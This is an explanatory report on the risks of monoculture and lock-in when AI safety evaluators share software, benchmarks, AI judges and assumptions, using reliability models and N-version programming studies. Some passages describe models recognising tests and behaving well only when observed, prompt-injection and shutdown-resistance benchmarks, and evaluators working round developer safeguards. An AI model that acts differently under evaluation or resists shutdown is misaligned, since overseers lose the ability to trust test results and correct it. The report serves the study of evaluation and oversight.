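# Research monoculture and lock-in as risks of shared AI safety evaluation practice

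## What safety evaluators share, and what could go wrong

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for abilities or tendencies that could lead to serious harm. Government institutes, AI companies and independent testers run these evaluations, often just before a new model is released. Companies and officials use the results to help judge whether the model's safeguards are strong enough. The practice is young, and the first government institutes date from November 2023.

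These evaluators increasingly work with the same software, guidance and grading methods. Sharing saves money and lets people compare different evaluators' results, but it can also lead to monoculture and lock-in, among other risks. In a monoculture, most of a field relies on the same methods, tools or assumptions, so one mistake can turn up everywhere. Lock-in occurs when a method stays in use because switching takes money and effort, even if a better one exists. There is little direct evidence that either has damaged AI safety evaluation, and much of the argument rests on models and on the experience of other fields.

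### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with a question about harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes mapping the path from an ability to the damage it could do, such as from coding skill to an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute calls this risk modelling. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, recently worked with the institute's US counterpart on a chemistry test called DualChem. The government picked the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The researchers wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model's answers to realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose, where the same process might yield a useful material or a dangerous one.

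Evaluators then have to turn the question into tasks. DualChem is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Experts assembled its 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. In other evaluations, the model has to carry out a task instead of answering questions. To test hacking skill, the UK institute often sets "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a general shift in this direction. It says early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, while current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps.

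Evaluators need an evaluation framework, which is software that gives the model its tasks, runs it, records what it does and scores the result. The UK institute wrote one, Inspect, and released it for anyone to use. When a task requires the model to take actions, the evaluator also puts a "scaffold" around the model, made up of tools, a prompting procedure and code that helps the model recover from errors.

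A low score may mean only that the prompt suited the model badly. Evaluators therefore spend effort on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, add tools, train the model a little further or find ways round the developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute admits that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated user might. If evaluators tune their set-up on the same tasks they use for the final test, the score overstates the model's ability, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

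Scoring is easy when a rule can do it, such as checking whether the model picked the right option or found the flag in a capture-the-flag task. Open-ended answers need a human expert or an AI judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers against a rubric. The UK institute has experts write the rubrics and calibrates its AI judges against experts' scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, recommends a similar check on a representative sample. It also warns that choosing to automate can draw evaluators towards what a machine can easily score and away from what they wanted to know.

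The last steps of an evaluation are a report and a decision. Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 models, which got about half the questions right on average; the best got about 67%. More troubling, models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that it is up to the government to decide what to do about that. The UK institute decides early on whether to keep testing a model. It has piloted three tiers of testing, starting with an automated round that takes a few days. Only a worrying or surprising result leads to slower work, which can extend to weeks of probing by experts and trials that compare people with and without the model's help. The institute does not treat a good result as a certificate of safety, because it thinks the science is too immature.

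### Who runs the tests

The UK body opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its directors still used that name in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which they published on 30 November. The American body also began as the AI Safety Institute. According to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed a wider change in the federal government, which now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

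Neither institute is a regulator in the usual sense. The UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The US institute works through voluntary agreements.

AI companies also test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical two-stage process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the protections are adequate. Outside testers can complement both stages, and the Forum gives "methodological independence" as one reason to hire them. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known outside testers. METR, a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Apollo Research (2026)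 announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and would sell monitoring products alongside its research and evaluations.

The independence of such testers is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests that companies run or vendors they choose. That leaves out the government institutes, though they too test with the companies' consent.

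At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The US was its first chair. In its mission statement, the Network set out to build "common best practices" for testing and to "drive technical alignment" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

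### Six layers at which evaluators can be alike

Two institutes can run identical software and still have little else in common, so it helps to ask where exactly they resemble each other.

1. Software. Many evaluators can run their tests on one framework. Nonprofits in several countries have taken up the UK institute's tools, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. A fault in how shared software runs a task or reads an answer could affect every evaluator that relies on that feature.

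2. Tasks. Evaluators can draw on the same benchmarks, and software can bring this about by itself, since Inspect and Moonshot, a framework from Singapore, both come with many public benchmarks already installed. Scale kept DualChem's questions private because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely: they get better at the test without getting better at the skill.

3. Judges. Two evaluators may write separate questions and still have the same language model grade the answers. The NAAIMES guidance asks for the same criteria, rubrics and graders whenever an evaluator compares models. That is sound for a single comparison. If every evaluator settled on the same grader, they would all inherit its blind spots.

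4. Elicitation. If everyone uses the same prompts and scaffolds, everyone can underestimate the same ability. The Network's guidance is looser here and lets the purpose of the test decide how far to standardise prompts.

5. Ideas about which harms matter. An evaluator finds only what it looks for. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the American institute towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The UK institute's early list also had chemical, biological and cyber misuse on it, but added effects on society, such as manipulation, and systems that act without much human oversight. A harm that is on nobody's list gets no test, however good the software.

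6. People and money. Alumni of OpenAI and Google staff the UK institute, which is becoming a model for other countries, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Outside testers also depend on the same few companies for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share a single connection to a model, with a cap on use, and who hit the cap before they can test thoroughly.

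### Four kinds of trouble

If most evaluators used the same language model to grade open answers, they would create a monoculture of judges. They would agree with one another even where the model was wrong, and outsiders would take the agreement as confirmation. In *Scaling sameness*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, raises the same concern about groups of AI agents that are meant to check each other's work: "In a monoculture, systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." Applying this argument to institutes is an inference, but the logic doesn't depend on who does the checking.

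Lock-in would occur if an institute knew its question set was outdated but kept it because a new set would prevent comparison with years of earlier scores. The Network's advice already mildly encourages this, since it tells evaluators choosing a benchmark to consider, among other practical factors, whether others have reported results on it. Static benchmarks, whose questions never change, may be a real example. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that they are poorly suited to studying deployed products, even though they once helped researchers pursue shared goals. It is harder to establish that they remain in use because switching would break comparison with earlier scores, since they are also cheap and easy to run.

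The UK institute's tiered testing could have a single point of failure, meaning one component whose failure defeats the whole system of checks. If the quick automated round misses a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the slower tests that might have found it. The institute itself listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question.

A common-cause failure occurs when several checks fail together because they share a component, method or assumption. Suppose three evaluators write their own tasks on their own software, but all assume that a model behaves under test as it does in ordinary use. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass all three evaluations, and the second and third would not have caught what the first missed.

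These problems overlap, but each can occur without the others. If every evaluator used Inspect but could move to another framework within a week, the field would have monoculture without lock-in. Lock-in can occur without monoculture if half the field is tied to an old benchmark that the other half never adopted. An institute that built its own screening test can have a single point of failure that no other institute shares. The three evaluators in the last example shared no software, tasks or judge. The number of organisations using the same tool is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how exposed the field is to these problems.

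### Too much common practice, or too little?

People who worry about convergence argue that a second evaluator who repeats the first one's method will catch mistakes in carrying it out, but not a flaw in the method itself. The AI Security Institute sees "immense and compound value" in approaching the problem from several angles. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) similarly argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* for admitting more members to the Network, because people with other viewpoints may notice safety problems that a narrower group would overlook. They also want the institutes to agree more on what counts as an adequate evaluation, and apparently consider the two aims compatible.

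Others think the field is currently too fragmented rather than too uniform. Before the international network of AI safety institutes first met, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that evaluators lacked agreement even on what a "frontier" model or a "secure" system is. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) also argues that proving a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive for a company, and that institutes can avoid duplicating each other's research by coordinating. There is some evidence of fragmentation in the wider study of AI evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of published work, shows that papers cluster into separate schools. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that third parties use standard methods to produce all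 the benchmark scores in model releases. But it also calls for diversity at one layer, and insists that no single funder should be the "linchpin" of any organisation.

So far, the Network's members have mostly agreed on how to conduct and report tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. They have not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, what to test first when money is short, or how flexible a report template should be. This should give some reassurance to people who fear monoculture, since a common way of reporting uncertainty reduces evaluators' independence very little. A common AI judge or list of harms would reduce it much more. Supporters and critics of shared practice can agree on a good deal once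 they specify which parts of an evaluation they mean. They still disagree about the parts where a shared approach makes results comparable but also leads evaluators to make the same mistakes. Whether to standardize those parts depends on how often evaluators who work alike are wrong about the same things.

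## How far evaluation practice has converged

Evaluators have converged most on the software they use. Their benchmarks have multiplied, though researchers who compared them found the same design choices recurring. Governments and companies have now promised to adopt common tools and methods but have not decided which ones.

### Software

Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK institute (UK AISI), has the best-documented adoption. UK AISI released the code in May 2024, and its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have since contributed. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built its own cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. Apollo Research builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. UK AISI says other government institutions have adopted it too, but does not name them and has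 an interest in making its product look popular. Still, METR and Apollo both now depend on software from the most prominent government institute.

Two evaluators can use Inspect and still run different tests. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the result. Evaluators can write all three themselves and use Inspect only to call the model, handle errors and keep the logs. Any bug in those functions would then affect all of them, but a badly worded question would affect only the evaluator who wrote it.

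Evaluators who run ready-made tests unchanged share much more than software, because they also adopt someone else's questions, prompts and scoring. UK AISI created *Inspect Evals*, a collection of such tests, with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, which maintains it. The collection launched in November 2024, held more than 90 evaluations by September 2025 and now has over 200. They include a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, Thai school exams and a test of how well a model operates the Vim text editor.

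Arcadia Impact lists METR, the research organisation RAND and the UK and US institutes among the users of Inspect Evals. It quotes a UK AISI staff member as saying that the US institute based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from cybersecurity competitions, on the public one in Inspect Evals. The two governments may therefore have measured hacking skill with some of the same code. Arcadia published these claims in a 2025 funding appeal, so it had good reason to stress how many people rely on its work.

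Arcadia also describes researchers using the ready-made tests in ways that matter less for a safety verdict, such as checking that they have connected a new model properly or making sense of a surprising result from another test. Eight staff at the UK and US institutes sent Arcadia detailed feedback in September 2025. Users reported problems including tests that failed without warning, and they ran their own quality checks as a result. Arcadia calls this a waste of time and a duplication of effort. The repeated checking is also a safeguard, since two teams who check the same code separately may find different bugs. Better maintenance would reduce the number of bugs but would also give users less reason to run their own checks.

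That maintenance depended on very few people. UK AISI's contract for late 2025 paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, and private donors then gave the $50,000 that Arcadia had asked for. One donor was Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research.

Evaluators have alternatives to Inspect. In its guidance, the Network mentions Singapore's Moonshot alongside Inspect each time it gives examples of evaluation software, and prefers neither. It recommends such frameworks because evaluators who write their own software tend to introduce errors, and because a framework makes the work easier for others to repeat. Both reasons are fair, but evaluators who write their own software are less likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else. The Network gives no figures for how many evaluators use either framework, so its guidance doesn't show whether many choose Moonshot.

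In mid-2026 UK AISI went beyond the framework and published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the machinery around it. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate is the framework for the tests themselves.
- Isolate keeps code that a model runs away from other systems, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control the cost.
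- Run gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale covers supercomputer hosting for the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

UK AISI suggests that organisations can use the design as a template for "building their own AISI", or use individual parts of it. An organisation that copied the whole design would have far more in common with UK AISI than one that only used Inspect. For example, it would host open-weight models the same way, and the Network warns that a hosting fault can weaken a model in ways that don't show up in average scores. The Playbook is too new for us to know how many organisations will copy all of it.

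### Written guidance

The Network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing, automated tests, most of which measure what a model can do.

Under this advice, an evaluator should first write down why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure, then survey the public benchmarks and read some of the questions by hand. It should avoid "saturated" benchmarks, where the best models all score too highly to be told apart. Next, it should split the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score alone. It should start with small runs to catch bugs, keep complete logs (including the AI judge's) and report its uncertainty. It should also read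 transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

Most of this would make evaluators more careful without making their methods more alike. Two evaluators could follow every step and still choose different benchmarks, prompts and judges.

One of the Network's recommendations could, however, make evaluators' results more alike. Because a badly hosted model may perform below its real ability, the Network tells evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large gaps. Large gaps often do indicate a fault, but the check does not prompt evaluators to look further when their scores match the developer's, even if both have made the same mistake. Over time, this could remove disagreement between evaluators more thoroughly than it removes errors. This is an inference from the procedure, and nobody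 has shown that it happens in practice.

The Network's document does not cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, or AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need specialist expertise, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. Nor does it explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. Common guidance therefore covers quick, cheap tests and mostly omits the harder work, which limits how far it can make evaluators' practices alike. Quick tests still matter, because the UK institute has used a round of fast automated tests to decide which models to examine more closely.

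Much of the Network's guidance comes from a few sources, so the ten members who put their names to it did not each arrive at it independently. The Network says it builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices from the US institute for automated benchmark tests. It takes its three design principles from that document, which are that results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It relies heavily on UK AISI for elicitation and refers readers to a starter kit from Singapore for testing applications.

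The US institute released the American document as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's own document, finished in July, still linked to that initial draft. Adoption is voluntary. The institute asked readers which practices were already established and which were only emerging, so it evidently did not think the field had settled the matter.

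Members have also divided up some of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when money is short. This spreads the work sensibly, but each question gets one institute's answer. The members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents, which would extend common guidance to an area where methods still vary a lot.

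### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron, governments and AI companies committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds that common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies would support this framework. The signatories want the Network to help make methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools.

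These promises carry different risks. A standard format for results does little to make evaluators repeat each other's errors, and it could expose differences that nobody notices now. Common tools and methods would affect the tests themselves. The declaration names no tool and sets no deadline, so the signatories could still satisfy it with several interchangeable methods. But they said they would build on existing frameworks, which favours whatever evaluators already use.

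The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, which would explain the added governments but not the missing company. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version does not.

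The missing signatories matter more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Only four of the Network's ten members are on the Dutch list: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The list omits the US, which produced NIST AI 800-2, and Singapore, which produced Moonshot. If nobody else joins, only part of the group that writes the guidance will share the common framework. The signatories have agreed to measure danger in similar ways, but Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers it weak.

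### Benchmarks

The number of benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely has grown quickly. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found two from 2023 and a total of 40 by early 2026. Research groups developed most of them independently, with their own scoring and their own ideas of what an attacker might do.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks to see whether this variety affects the results. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules when it is under pressure to hit a performance target.

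They then ranked the models on each benchmark and measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. With m benchmarks and n models, and leaving aside a correction for ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S measures how widely the models' rank totals spread around their average. If every benchmark ranks the models identically, the totals spread as far as they can and W is 1. If the rankings have nothing to do with each other, a model's high and low places tend to cancel out, and W averages 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues got 0.10, which is lower than chance would produce on average. Random rankings would give at least that much agreement about 94% of the time.

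The result is weaker evidence of a fragmented field than it appears, mainly because the benchmarks measure different things. A model may be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting a trap in an email, so tests of those two skills can rank models differently without either test being wrong.

InjecAgent also adds almost nothing to the comparison, because nearly every model ties for first place and so the results can't show whether it agrees with other tests. Its attacks never succeeded against ten of the eleven models with complete results, and succeeded 2% of the time against the other.

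The AgentDojo scores also deserve some suspicion. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every InjecAgent attack and essentially none of AgentDojo's, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues think the vulnerability is real, because the models' ranking stayed much the same across four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. That check would reveal a fault in one workplace, but not a scoring fault that affected all of them. The researchers calculated attack success by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" score from 1. If they misread the direction of that score, the ranking would be reversed in every workplace, and the strongest correlation in the study, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but someone should check before treating the result as evidence that safety tests contradict each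 other.

The design of the benchmarks is better evidence, and it suggests instead that practice has converged. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 put the agent in a simplified, isolated environment, while only five use a more realistic container or a live system. Twenty-six limit the agent to a fixed set of tools. Only six test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resistance to being shut down. Twenty-four measure unsafe behaviour without checking whether the agent still does useful work, so a model that refused everything could get an excellent score. None focuses mainly on robustness, such as whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request. Twelve use the share of successful attacks as their main measure, which Li and colleagues call a "local metric monoculture".

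*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits in a broader review of 210 safety benchmarks. It classified 170 of them (81%) as testing for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts for getting round a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new versions of expected risks, and only two looked for unforeseen ones. About a third stated clearly which risks they covered and which they left out.

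Yu and colleagues also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which can hide differences in how many harmful answers users receive. When they studied Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, it refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. But real users ask for hateful content more often. Accounting for this, the researchers estimated about 70 harmful answers per million queries for hateful content, against roughly ten for self-harm. Evaluators could run dozens of pass-or-fail benchmarks without detecting this difference.

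Both reviews count published benchmarks but not how often evaluators run them, so a test that every institute uses carries the same weight as one that nobody uses. Because they cover only published work, they also leave out the private tests that institutes and companies write for themselves, which might be more or less varied than the public ones.

### Judges and elicitation

Li and colleagues count only seven of these 40 agent benchmarks as relying on an AI judge, though they describe AI judges as the dominant approach. Another 28 use fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent sent a forbidden email. Four combine methods, and one uses rubrics written by people.

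Benchmark designers who use AI judges have not all picked the same one. Agent-SafetyBench uses a small model trained specifically for judging. In the comparison of twelve models, GPT-5.4 graded AgentHarm and was also one of the models tested. For ODCV-Bench, four models acted as judges, and the researchers excluded a judge's score when the tested model came from the same family as the judge. The Network similarly advises evaluators to consider using several judges or several rubrics and to calculate how well they agree. Different judges may still make the same mistakes.

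Evaluators have a common procedure for elicitation but choose their own prompts. The procedure uses the Network's three-way division of tasks, for which the Network refers readers to UK AISI's protocol, to guide the search for good prompts. Ready-made tests make this freedom harder to use. Arcadia Impact reported in 2025 that users who wanted to change a solver or scorer in Inspect Evals often had to edit the source code. Some users presumably kept the default, along with its author's approach to eliciting a model's best performance.

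### Are tasks fragmented and assumptions shared?

Evaluation software is shared, at least among the institutes and testers that have said what they use. The assumptions behind the tests are also shared, at least in published benchmarks. The tasks themselves appear fragmented.

Evaluation tasks have only partly converged. Their content varies enormously, but most agent benchmarks place a model with limited tools in a simplified setting and count its failures. Researchers will learn less from another benchmark of this type than the growing total suggests, because it will probably miss the same things as the existing ones. The variety in content is still useful because a leaked question or an error in an answer key affects only one benchmark, which would not be the case if everyone ran the same test.

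As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that covers every category of risk. If the existing tests are as alike as their review indicates, dropping many of them would lose little information. The choice of benchmarks would matter a great deal, however, because a set drawn from today's would have no test devoted mainly to robustness, and evaluators everywhere would share that gap. Li and colleagues put new robustness tests first on their list of priorities, so they would presumably want those before anyone fixed the set.

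The table below rates how far evaluation practice has converged on each of the six layers where evaluators can be alike. The ratings cover only the evaluators and benchmarks for which there is public evidence, and the last row has the least evidence.

| Layer | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Shared | UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and other government institutions use Inspect. Moonshot is an alternative, but the Network gives no figures for its use. |
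| Tasks | Fragmented | Li and colleagues count 40 agent-safety benchmarks, up from two in 2023. Their content differs, but 34 use simplified, isolated environments. |
| Judges | Mixed | Only seven of those 40 benchmarks rely on an AI judge, and the judges vary. |
| Elicitation | Mixed | The Network recommends one procedure for tuning but lets prompts differ. Ready-made tests come with default prompts and tools. |
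| Ideas about which harms matter | Shared | The Paris signatories stress cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control, which overlap with the UK and US institutes' priorities. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks test only known, predefined risks. |
| People and money | Mixed | UK AISI pays for work on tests that other institutes use, and a former UK AISI engineer became the project's technical lead. Volunteers and private donors also support it. |

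## How one error can reach every evaluator

If five evaluators test a model and none of them finds a dangerous ability, their agreement may be little better evidence than a single result if they would all have missed the ability for the same reason. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety evaluation, but researchers have measured it in software and, more recently, in AI judges. Reliability engineers also have a simple model that shows why it matters so much.

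### A common cause

Suppose five evaluators each have a 0.2 chance of missing a particular danger. If their misses are independent, meaning that one evaluator's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose that a small share of each evaluator's misses comes from something they have in common, such as a coding error like the one that turned up in the Network's pilot testing. Engineers call this share β (beta). In the beta-factor model, the common cause makes every component fail at once, and all other failures are independent. If p is one evaluator's chance of a miss, the chance that all n evaluators miss the danger is roughly

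βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that a common cause makes every evaluator miss the danger, and the second is the chance that they all miss it separately. With β = 0.1 and five evaluators, the total is 0.02 + 0.18⁵, or about 0.0202, which is roughly one in 50. That is about 63 times the chance for fully independent evaluators, even though nine-tenths of each evaluator's misses are still independent of the others'.

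| Evaluators | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.0202 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0200 |

Going from one evaluator to three greatly reduces the probability that all of them miss the danger, even with a common cause. Adding more helps very little, because with β at 0.1 the probability cannot fall below 0.02. Reducing what the evaluators share works better. With β at 0.05, the probability for three evaluators is 0.017, lower than any number of evaluators could reach with β at 0.1.

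The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated β for safety evaluators. The model is also crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a manual for engineering software, calls it the most basic model of common causes, because every component fails whenever the common cause occurs. In practice, a bug in shared evaluation software might spoil three evaluators' results but not those of two others who never use the faulty feature. Nuclear engineers mostly use more detailed models that allow for this. Partial failures would lower the floor, but some floor would remain as long as any cause could affect every evaluator.

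### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method depends on the versions failing independently, because otherwise the majority answer can be wrong even when some versions are right.

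Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

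Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others checked for only one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Working at separate institutions did not help either, since every shared fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the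 most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs and did not prove N-version programming useless. They concluded that the technique may be less reliable than theory predicts. Its supporters criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused the critics of inaccuracies.

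Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 AI models and asked each to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

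Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is far too large when the points lie nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in models from several companies, even though using different languages and models was supposed to provide variety.

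Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the technique useful, because majority votes among three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. They also found that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 10,296 of those trios were bound to get every vote right, because they included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed by themselves. In the 7,000 other possible trios, at least two programs had faults, and voting removed all the failures in only 1,548 of them.

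The trios that failed got about 416 tests wrong on average, and none got more than 419 wrong. Voting eliminated errors peculiar to one program, including those of an outlier that had failed more than 10,000 times, but not the errors that many programs shared. A second or third safety evaluator probably offers similar protection, in that it is likely to catch the first one's blunders but unlikely to catch a mistake they all tend to make.

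A broader study suggests that varying the model helps more than varying the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the proportion that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the improvement they would have expected from programs that failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, that share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. If the same holds for AI judges, an evaluator who rewrites a rubric but uses the same judge model as other evaluators will gain little independence.

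Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs failed together more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the permitted size. That would be a problem for safety testers, who care most about unusual situations, but the comparison overstates the difference. Their score for failing together rises with the number of tests, and they ran about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

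### Dangers that are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still fail together, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

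P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Independence would give p² alone. Two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated this with coins. Suppose that two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and that we choose the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they are tossed under the same condition, even though neither coin influences the other.

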